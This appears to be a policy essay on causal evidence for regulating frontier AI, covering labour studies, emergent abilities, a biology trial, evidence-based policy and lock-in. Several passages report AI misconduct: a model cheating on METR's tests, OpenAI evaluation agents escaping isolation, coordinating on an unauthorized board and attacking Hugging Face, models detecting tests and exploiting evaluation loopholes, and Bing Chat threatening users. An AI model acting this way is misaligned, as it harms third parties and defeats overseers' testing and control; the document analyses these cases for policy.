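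Spillover adds a problem that better controls would not remove. Suppose 100 young people work in jobs exposed to AI and 100 in other jobs. AI eliminates ten of the exposed jobs, and the ten young people who would have held them find work in the other group. Employment is now 18 per cent lower in exposed jobs than in the others (90 against 110), but no young person is out of work. Part of the gap arises because AI enlarged the comparison group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure groups, which is somewhat reassuring. However, a graduate who gives up on programming and takes a first job in a shop would not count as switching, because they had no earlier job.

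This may partly explain why a study of unemployment found less cause for concern. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations that allow remote work. Their result and the payroll result can both be true, because the graduate in the shop counts as employed in the unemployment study and as missing from an exposed occupation in the payroll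 study.

Administrative data give the Stanford team's findings some support. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, compared combinations of industry and state. In the fifth of them most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. However, hiring fell immediately, which counts slightly against the AI explanation because few employers can have reorganized their work around a chatbot within weeks.

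Economists can test one small part of AI's effect on hiring with a randomized experiment. In *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026), managers at 1,435 German firms were randomly assigned to read about either routine work or work that required judgement, which in both cases the firm needed done. Managers who read about the work that required judgement were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, and they put more weight on having a person check the results. Because the assignment was random, the description caused the difference. But the managers were answering a hypothetical question, so the experiment cannot show whom they later hired.

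AI has probably eliminated some young people's jobs in the most exposed occupations. The main evidence is that the losses are concentrated where AI automates tasks. Economists still don't know how many, even though they have millions of records and governments count job losses every month. Estimates range from almost none to nearly a fifth of young people's jobs in these occupations.

### Sudden abilities

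Even if researchers accurately measured the effect of one model, they would still need to know whether a somewhat larger model would have a somewhat larger effect. That depends on whether abilities grow gradually or jump.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. In arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers, for example, versions of GPT-3 got almost every answer wrong until training computation reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then accuracy rose sharply. If dangerous abilities emerged in the same way, tests on current models would give no warning that later models will have them.

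Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced the jumps. If a correct answer has *L* symbols and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer produces a score of roughly *p*^*L*. For a ten-symbol answer, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the score from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent, and raising it to 0.95 brings the score to 60 per cent. Steady improvement in the model can therefore look like a sudden jump in its score. They found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large test collection, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the scores rose smoothly.

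Later work gave both sides some support. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until training loss fell below a certain value, even when they used smoother scores. Snell and colleagues showed in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that some jumps are predictable. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the jump appear earlier, and used the results to forecast when models without that training would improve. The forecasts worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed the published evidence in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases.

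So some of the early jumps came from the scoring and others did not, and forecasts are more trustworthy over short distances. This gives a regulator only limited reassurance, because an attack that needs ten steps in a row is also all-or-nothing. If a model's reliability at each step rises gradually from 80 to 95 per cent and nobody can retry a failed step, its chance of completing the attack rises from 11 to 60 per cent. A tester then needs both the smooth score, which better describes the model's skill, and the jumpy score, which better describes the harm.

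Another problem with the example rule is that abilities do not depend only on training. Kolt and colleagues point out that reasoning models, which do extra computation while working on an answer, have gained new abilities as developers increased that computation. A developer could therefore make a model more capable after training without changing the figure that the compute threshold uses.

### Few events and a moving treatment

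The most serious harms are too rare to measure with ordinary statistics. About four years have passed since ChatGPT's release without an AI-caused catastrophe. If the chance of one were the same every year, that record would rule out only yearly chances above 53 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The threshold in the break-even calculation for the example rule was a 1.9 per cent yearly chance of an attack. Ruling out a chance above that from the historical record alone would take about 156 years without an attack.

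Researchers can observe more events by studying a step that comes before the harm. Hong and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial run from June to August 2025. They asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models, and the other had to rely on the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the workflow, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference was far from statistically significant.

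The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI moderately reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them.

The trial does provide useful evidence against the strongest claims made at the time about chatbots and amateur bioweapons. Only four of the 77 novices with access to mid-2025 models finished the workflow, so the true success rate for people like these was probably below 13 per cent. The trial also shows that high scores on written biology tests do not translate directly into skill at the bench.

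The trial does not show that AI had no effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6 per cent, a trial of this size would probably have missed the effect about seven times in ten. The rate would have had to more than triple, to around 22 per cent, for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the change. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who might benefit more than novices because they can recognize a bad suggestion, or less because they need less help.

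Unlike a drug, the treatment tested in the 2025 trial has since changed. "Access to the best AI models" now includes several newer generations, and people have had more practice using them. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 model. The 2025 result is a fair baseline for older models, but it doesn't prove that current ones are safe or that the next trial must find a large effect.

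A cause, such as a model's capability, can be as hard to measure as its effects. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with 50% reliability, measured in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026 METR published estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests, and METR did not regard the numbers as robust. A law that imposed duties at, say, 40 hours would cover the model under one reasonable scoring method and exempt it under another.

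### One incident with several causes

On 11–13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

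There is no serious doubt that AI agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which makes it easier to explain than a change in the job market. It is still hard to trace to a single cause because so many things contributed. The agents were capable enough to break in and could coordinate, their isolation failed, the scoring system gave them something to look for, Hugging Face had a weakness they could exploit, and nobody stopped them in time. Changing any one of these might have prevented the attack or kept it small.

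When causes combine in this way, each one's effect depends on the others. As a hypothetical example with two causes, suppose the chance of a break-in is 1 per cent with weak agents and strong isolation, 2 per cent if either the agents are capable or the isolation is poor but not both, and 40 per cent if both are true. More capable agents then add one percentage point to the risk when isolation is strong and 38 when it is poor, so the effect of capability will differ between laboratories.

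We also could not work out what share of the blame belongs to each cause by learning more about the incident. In this example, going from poor to strong isolation would remove 38 of the 40 points of risk, and so would going from capable to weak agents. The two effects add up to 76 points, nearly twice the total risk. Lawyers and insurers can still divide responsibility by an agreed convention.

The sociologist Charles Perrow called failures of this kind "normal accidents" because he thought they were bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to respond. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the idea to AI agents and concludes that governments should assume such accidents will keep happening. Perrow's argument gives a reason to doubt that anyone could have listed every possible failure beforehand, but failures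 that are hard to predict may still be traceable afterward. Investigators reconstructed much of the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks.

The incident also poses a problem for the example rule, because the attack happened during the kind of test the rule would require, and the testing arrangements were part of the cause. A legislator who looked only at harm after release would have missed it. Kolt and colleagues make the related point that severe AI risks may come from the incentives and corporate structures around a model as well as from defects in it.

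### What more data could settle

People who call AI too complex for causal analysis often fail to separate effects that are hard to isolate from effects that nobody has done the work to measure. The biology trial is an example of the second kind. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and they would need to repeat the trial as models improve. That is expensive but ordinary science. Economists could also narrow the dispute over remote work if they obtained records of which firms adopted AI and when. The records would be imperfect evidence because firms that adopt AI early differ from the rest. Research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms that took up remote work were also more likely to take up AI later, so remote work may have contributed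 to AI's effect as well as being an alternative explanation for the changes attributed to AI.

There are other effects that no study can isolate. When a developer releases a model worldwide, researchers have no world without the release to compare with. Countries that restrict access are not a clean comparison, because they still trade with the others and suffer attacks from them. The effect of the release on the world's economy or on the risk of war has a definite meaning, *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), the outcome with the release minus the outcome without it. But every estimate of *Y*(0) will rest on assumptions that nobody can check by comparison. Rare disasters pose much the same problem, because AI would change many times over before there were enough of them to count.

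Some causal questions can't be answered as asked. "What has AI done to employment?" has no answer until someone specifies the alternative to compare against. That could be a world with no language models, one where they stopped improving in 2022, or one where companies had them but could not use them to replace staff. Each gives a different *Y*(0). Dividing blame for the Hugging Face attack is similarly difficult because the causes worked jointly.

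A government can often avoid these questions by asking what effect one change would have. OpenAI could rerun its evaluation in a simulated network with stronger isolation and see whether the agents still got out, without anyone deciding what share of the July attack poor isolation caused. Part of the example rule can be tested in a similar way. Researchers can plant hidden abilities in models and measure how often the required tests find them, but they will never be able to count the attacks prevented when a developer found a dangerous ability and held the model back.

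## How much causal evidence is enough to act

Some of the evidence a government would like about frontier AI will arrive late, and some will never arrive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this problem the "evidence dilemma", which Singer and colleagues used to explain SB 53. AI models improve within months, but studies of their effects take much longer. An early rule may therefore be useless or even harmful, while a late one may leave people exposed to harm.

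More than 100 experts contributed to the assessment, which doesn't recommend any policy. Bengio and colleagues found solid evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For harms that depend on future capabilities, they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also found little evidence about how well developers' safety practices work outside the laboratory. The dilemma therefore affects both claims behind the example rule: that AI causes a harm and that the rule reduces it.

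### The case for a high bar

People who want strong evidence before a government acts think the burdens of a rule are real, while the harms it is meant to prevent are often guesses. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, and several colleagues wrote a letter opposing California's SB 1047, saying there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful, because nobody has past data to calibrate them. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep to existing law until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what older computer systems already make possible. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all of these people to answer them.

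Two long-standing critics of environmental alarm make a similar case in Breakthrough Journal. They accept that AI brings real risks, but they want people to examine how each catastrophe would actually happen and what assumptions lie behind precise-looking figures. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones, and the remedies are less sweeping than the alarm suggests. They also point out that the prominent incidents all involved models in settings designed to test their limits. That is a fair point about where the incidents began, but the damage from the attack on Hugging Face spread beyond the test setting to a real company.

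It is sensible to ask about marginal risk, since it is the causal effect of AI, but it is hard to measure. The biology trial was an attempt to measure it for novices, and the result was imprecise and soon out of date.

Another argument for the high bar is that a government that acts on weak evidence may never find out it was wrong. Nobody can count the useful products that a mistaken rule prevented, just as nobody can count the attacks that a good rule prevented.

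### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues object to making all regulation wait for evidence, because developers hold much of that evidence and have reasons to withhold it. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that led to it. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, so a government that looks only at existing studies will neglect harms that are harder to measure.

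Casper and colleagues argue that industries have historically used demands for proof to delay action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print these statements next to one from the Lofgren letter and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who helped run its campaign of delay and later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

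Casper and colleagues then separate two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems, and *process* rules limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing information. They propose 15 goals for process rules.

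| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Build expertise | 1. A government institute that studies risks and evaluates systems |
| Make developers document their work | 2. Registration of frontier models; 3. intended uses and basic facts; 4. internal risk assessments; 5. independent risk assessments; 6. plans to reduce risks; 7. monitoring after release; 8. security measures; 9. computing resources; 10. shutdown procedures |
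| Let others check the documents | 11. Full access for authorities and an edited version for the public; 12. power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its rivals' |
| Reveal what happens in use | 13. Labels on AI-generated content; 14. protection for whistleblowers; 15. incident reports |

Record-keeping requirements matter partly because companies now have a legal reason not to write dangers down. An engineer's emailed warning can help someone who sues the company. If every developer had to keep records of dangers and a court could compare them, a developer with unusually poor practices would face greater legal risk.

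Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions against 15 goals in February 2025. The EU fully met nine and the United States met one, though California has since passed SB 53.

This argument supports the example rule because it is a process rule. The argument does not support the stricter version in the same way, because a duty to act on the results would limit what developers may release. Casper and colleagues also defend compute thresholds for process rules. They argue that the risk of catching the wrong company is practically negligible, because that company would only do some unnecessary paperwork. That is true of registration, but thorough testing takes skilled staff and can delay a release.

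A process rule can also produce bad evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a dangerous model passed the required test, officials could be more confident and less well informed than before the rule. Someone therefore also has to check whether the tests are reliable.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticize, have moved closer to their critics' position. In 2024 they wrote that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found their proposals vague and complained that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to industry. The following year the same 17 people and three others published a fuller version in the journal *Science*, with several such ties disclosed. They now advise governments to encourage testing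 before release, monitor harm afterwards, and require major companies to tell the public more about their safety practices. They also recommend protecting independent researchers, whose attempts to get past a model's safeguards may violate the developer's terms of service. Like their critics, they warn that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries exploited uncertainty.

Calling a policy "evidence-based" explains little by itself, because fields differ in what they count as evidence. Health officials usually mean trials and observational data, whereas economic officials also accept theory and forecasts. An AI regulator therefore has to choose a standard of evidence before it can judge whether a proposal meets it.

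Support for rules that produce evidence is now broad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers agree on, for example, favours reporting by frontier developers. It is harder to say what evidence would justify a costly limit on what developers may build or release. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, rejects both waiting for definitive proof and imposing broad restrictions on speculative claims, which leaves a wide range of options in between.

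### What the historical cases leave out

Tobacco and fossil fuels both turned out to be harmful, and anyone who looks only at such cases will find that delay was a mistake. To learn anything from an industry's demand for more proof, we would also need to know how often industries make that demand when their products are safe.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 out of 100 alarms about new products are correct, and that companies ask for more proof in 95 per cent of cases whether or not the alarm is correct. They would then ask for it in 95 cases, 19 of which involve a real danger. A company's demand for more proof is therefore a reason to look at the evidence ourselves, but it leaves the chance of a real danger at 20 per cent.

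False alarms do happen. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine gave roughly one in 100,000 of them a paralysing illness. A year later, regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats, but researchers eventually found that the mechanism behind the tumours does not operate in people. There is at least one minor example in AI, from 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

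False alarms may be less common than critics of precaution believe. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms for the European Environment Agency in 2013 and judged that only four, including swine flu and saccharin, were in fact false alarms. This is evidence against a popular list of examples, but we can't infer from it what share of all alarms are false. If a government bans a harmless product early, nobody may ever study it closely enough to show that it is harmless.

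The tobacco comparison has another weakness, which is that much of the evidence on the gravest AI risks does not exist yet. The tobacco industry was disputing studies of very large numbers of smokers, from which the US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

A closer comparison is with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the ozone hole. The government acted on a well-understood chemical process before anyone had observed the worst damage. This is still a case where the harm proved real, but it shows that a prediction can rest on more than speculation.

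### Causal evidence without an experiment

Researchers built the case against smoking without an experiment that made people smoke. In a 1965 lecture, Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician who had helped establish the link with lung cancer, listed nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal. The table applies them to the claim that more capable AI models lead to more successful cyberattacks.

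| Hill's viewpoint | Question | The cyberattack claim |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? | Unknown, without a count of attacks with and without AI |
| Consistency | Do different people find it in different places? | Several developers report that attackers use their models |
| Specificity | Does this cause go with this particular effect? | Weak, since attacks have many other causes |
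| Temporality | Did the cause come first? | Clear in some incidents, but attacks were common before AI |
| Gradient | Does more of the cause bring more of the effect? | Better models do better on hacking tests, but real attacks are harder to compare |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Strong, since models can find software flaws and write malicious code |
| Coherence | Does it fit other knowledge? | Yes, attackers already use automated tools |
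| Experiment | Does changing the cause change the effect? | Researchers can test this in simulated networks |
| Analogy | Do similar causes have similar effects? | Earlier hacking tools made attacks easier |

Hill did not intend his nine viewpoints as a checklist. He said that none of them could prove or disprove causation and that none was indispensable (although a cause cannot come after its effect). The table contains good evidence that AI helps some attackers, but poor evidence for any particular number of extra attacks.

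Hill also thought that the evidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight evidence", because little would be lost if the suspicion proved wrong. He would want "very strong evidence" before making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoy. By the same reasoning, a duty to report test results needs less evidence than a ban on a model.

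AI researchers can supply evidence of a mechanism more easily than anything else on Hill's list, but such evidence can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a later randomized trial 7.7 per cent of patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 3.0 per cent on a placebo. Each step in the reasoning had looked sound, but the reasoning left out another effect of the drugs. A testing rule could fail in the same way if passing the test made customers less careful.

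The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has shown that even a good experiment in one place is not enough to establish that a policy will work in another. In her account, a cause produces its effect only when other conditions, called *support factors*, are also present. Striking a match, for example, lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen. Similarly, a policy that worked in an experiment will work elsewhere only if the new place has the necessary support factors.

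Her best-known example is class size. In the 1980s, a large randomized experiment in Tennessee found that pupils learned more in smaller classes. California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, with disappointing results. Tennessee had enough teachers and classrooms for its experiment, but California had to hire thousands of teachers quickly, many of them not fully qualified, and turn other rooms into classrooms.

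Pre-release testing also depends on support factors. One developer may test its models voluntarily, with safety staff who have the time to do it properly and the power to delay a launch. A law requiring a second developer to run the same test would not give its staff that time or power. Cartwright's point therefore weakens the case for the example rule, but it also weakens the demand for an experiment first, because a successful trial at one laboratory would leave the government with much of the same uncertainty about the others.

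### Leaded petrol

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), an American appeals court had to decide whether such mixed evidence was enough. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce, in steps, the lead in petrol to an average of half a gram per gallon by 1979. Companies that made lead additives sued.

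Nobody doubted that lead is poisonous in large doses. But people also absorbed it from food, water and paint, so the agency could not isolate the harm that came from cars. The agency relied on several imperfect kinds of evidence. Calculations showed how much inhaled lead should reach the blood. Surveys compared blood lead in people with different exposures, although some results conflicted. Clinical studies showed what lead did to the body. The agency also hypothesized, but could not prove, that children were swallowing lead from exhaust fumes that had settled in dust.

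A three-judge panel ruled against the EPA, but the full court reversed that decision five to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the agency could not act on a hunch, but it could draw a conclusion from the evidence as a whole, even if no single study proved the case. Because the statute was precautionary and the science uncertain, the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". He also wrote that danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm can justify action.

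Average blood lead in the United States fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, roughly in line with the fall in lead in petrol. This was strong evidence for reducing lead in petrol, but the EPA made its rule before it had that evidence.

*Ethyl* is a good precedent for acting without isolating a cause, though a limited one for AI. The court was interpreting a statute that told the agency to guard against danger, and in the *Benzene* case four years later the Supreme Court read a different statute more strictly. The remedy in *Ethyl* was also much simpler. Reducing lead in petrol reduces lead in exhaust fumes, whatever drivers and refiners think about the rule, but nobody can be as sure that requiring a test makes a model safer.

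### A decision rule

Wright's idea that a small chance of a large harm can be enough has a simple mathematical form. A government should act if

*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* its size, *e* the share of it that the rule prevents, and *C* the cost of the rule. This is the break-even calculation from the discussion of official guidance, now with round numbers. Let *C* be 1, *L* be 200 and *e* be 0.25. The yearly probability must then exceed 1 ÷ (200 × 0.25), or 2 per cent.

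A government does not have to believe that the harm is likely, because the harm would cost 200 times as much as the rule. A cheaper measure can be justified at a lower probability of harm. If a reporting duty cost 0.05 times as much as the rule and prevented only 5 per cent of the harm, the probability would need to exceed 0.05 ÷ (200 × 0.05), or 0.5 per cent. This argument for process rules holds only if the cost falls by a larger proportion than the effect does.

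The formula is much less helpful when people disagree about *p*. Suppose one camp puts it at 10 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent. The first expects the rule to prevent harm worth 5, and the second expects 0.05. Since the rule costs 1, both camps can apply the formula correctly and reach opposite conclusions. The average benefit is about 2.5, but nearly all of that comes from the first camp's estimate. Someone who loses the argument about *p* can still justify the rule by raising *L*. If the harm were 10,000 times larger, a probability of one in 500,000 would be enough. The critics in Breakthrough Journal are right to distrust a conclusion that depends on such a number.

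People argue less about *e*, although it matters just as much.

| Share of the harm the rule prevents (*e*) | Probability of harm needed to justify the rule |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Below 0.5 per cent | No probability is high enough |

Someone certain that AI will cause a disaster should still reject a rule that would prevent almost none of it. Bengio and colleagues found that evidence on how well current safety practices work is limited, so a reasonable official could choose almost any row except perhaps the first.

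The values of *p* and *e* may also depend on each other. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In one, models are fairly safe and easy to test, so *p* is 1 per cent and *e* is 45 per cent. In the other, models are dangerous and can tell when somebody is testing them, so *p* is 9 per cent and *e* is 5 per cent. The benefit is 0.9 in each situation, which is less than the cost. Averaging *p* and *e* before multiplying them gives 5 per cent and 25 per cent, and therefore a benefit of 2.5, which wrongly suggests a clear case for the rule. This mistake overstates the benefit of a rule whose tests fail in the most dangerous cases.

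The formula also treats the decision as final, so it leaves out option value and anything the government would learn from the tests. It still helps show where people disagree. For example, two officials who agree on *p* but not on *e* need better studies of testing rather than another forecast of catastrophe.

### Who supplies the evidence, and how firmly to state it

American agencies collect much of their outside evidence by inviting public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The paper investigates whether companies dominate the process by supplying more technical material than anyone else.

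In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. About 42 per cent of all citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. More than half of the commenters cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of these self-citations. Those 38 included more civil society groups than businesses.

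Tran and colleagues think the low business figures conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which may be a way to delay regulation. Their data do not quite show this. They counted sources without examining how commenters used them, and a company that cites little may leave the legal and official sources to its trade association, as some seem to do, judging by the figures. Tran and colleagues also call civil society groups "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of source, but a group can cite widely and still choose only sources that agree with it. The study also did not count separately the sources that concerned the harm and those that concerned the remedy, which would have helped in applying the decision rule.

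A government that has weighed this evidence must also decide how confidently to present its conclusion. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) propose requiring analysts to disclose the assumptions and omissions that matter, keep rival causal accounts open to debate, accept "we cannot tell" as a legitimate finding, and give a causal claim only as much authority as the evidence supports. They developed these requirements for audits of whether algorithms treat people fairly. As a demonstration, they ran three causal inference methods on the same income data and got conflicting results about which causal pathways were present.

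Most of this applies easily to the example rule. The government could publish its estimate of *e* and the assumptions behind it, alongside a rival account in which attackers switch to another model. The fourth requirement is harder to apply. Zanna and colleagues want both the claim and institutional action to be proportionate to the evidence, although they do not want governments to wait for certainty. Under the decision rule, action also depends on the size of the harm and the cost of the remedy, so weak evidence can sometimes justify a fairly demanding measure. The two ideas are compatible if a government matches its claims to the evidence, and its actions to both the evidence and the stakes. It could then adopt the testing rule because a 2 per cent chance of disaster seems plausible, while telling the public that nobody has measured that chance.

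## How early choices lock in technologies and rules

The decision rule *p* × *L* × *e* > *C* gives the same answer next year as this year if its four numbers don't change. People who want governments to act early think the rule leaves out path dependence, because a technology or law may be easy to change at first and very hard to change later.

### An urn and a market

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each time someone draws a ball at random, they return it with another of the same colour. The chance that the first three draws are all red is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. The chance of three heads in a row from a fair coin is only 1/8, because earlier tosses do not affect later ones. After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the share of red balls less, so the share settles, but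 it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who found an urn with 90 per cent red balls would be wrong to infer that red was better.

The economist Brian Arthur applied similar reasoning to markets. The best-known version is by Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, and an earlier working paper, by Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, goes through the steps. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have *increasing returns*, meaning that each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because its makers learn from experience. The value of A to a buyer is

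*a* + *r* × (number of people who have already chosen A)

where *a* is how much the buyer likes A for its own sake and *r* is the gain from each earlier adopter. The value of B has the same form, with *b* in place of *a*. A buyer who prefers A will still choose B if B's lead is greater than (*a* − *b*) ÷ *r*.

Suppose everyone gets a benefit of 10 from their favourite technology and 8 from the other, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.2 to its benefit. Buyers abandon their favourite once its rival is more than 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 adopters ahead. The lead goes up and down at random until one technology is 11 ahead, which takes 121 buyers on average, and everyone after that chooses the leader. Each technology wins half the time. An economist who knew every buyer's tastes could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one.

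The technology that wins may also be the worse one. In another of Arthur's examples, the first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B improves faster and would be better for everyone if enough people used it. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody adopts B. By then a small subsidy for B is useless because A's advantage keeps growing, and a large one could shift the whole market to B. Arthur therefore advised a government with a clear favourite to support it at the outset.

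These results depend on the assumptions. In the 1983 model, buyers can't wait, nobody owns either technology, and the benefits of adoption keep growing. If the benefits level off, both technologies may survive.

### The keyboard dispute

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival designs soon eliminated the jamming. But touch typing developed on QWERTY machines, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY as well.

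David attributed this to three conditions: keyboards and typists' skills had to match, a layout became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and typists could not easily unlearn a layout. Manufacturers could change keyboards cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. David thought the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to the rival Dvorak layout gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

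*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that the QWERTY keyboard is inferior to Dvorak. The Navy study that favored Dvorak was poorly controlled, and August Dvorak himself seems to have been involved in it. In a 1956 test for the US government, experienced typists who retrained on Dvorak did no better than colleagues who got extra practice on QWERTY.

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, go further and call QWERTY a near-optimal solution to jamming. They cite a count from Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* (about 145,000 words), in which letters with neighbouring typebars follow each other 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. This is good evidence that Sholes's layout was not an accident, but David never claimed otherwise. His argument was about why the layout survived once jamming no longer mattered.

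The dispute had consequences beyond typing. *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 2013) points out that lock-in arguments soon featured in antitrust cases, most famously the one against Microsoft.

### What a government would have to show

People often use the term "path dependence" for three different claims. Liebowitz and Margolis separate them in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, using the victory of VHS over Betamax in home video recorders as an illustration.

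| Degree | The claim | What it would mean for VHS |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice had lasting effects but did no harm | The formats were equally good and chance decided |
| Second | The choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known at the time | Betamax proved better only after VHS had won |
| Third | People knew of a better outcome that was feasible, and missed it | Most buyers preferred Betamax, but each was unaware that the others did too |

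Sony nearly monopolized the American market with Betamax for almost two years, but VHS overtook it within months of its American launch. VHS had a larger cassette and could record for longer. When Betamax reached two hours, VHS reached four. This history doesn't fit any of the stories in which the worse format won.

Only a third-degree claim justifies intervention by itself. A first-degree outcome leaves nothing to correct, and preventing a second-degree mistake would have required knowledge that nobody had. To make a third-degree claim about AI, a government would have to show that a better alternative exists, that somebody knew this or could have found out while people could still choose it, and that the gain from switching exceeds the full cost.

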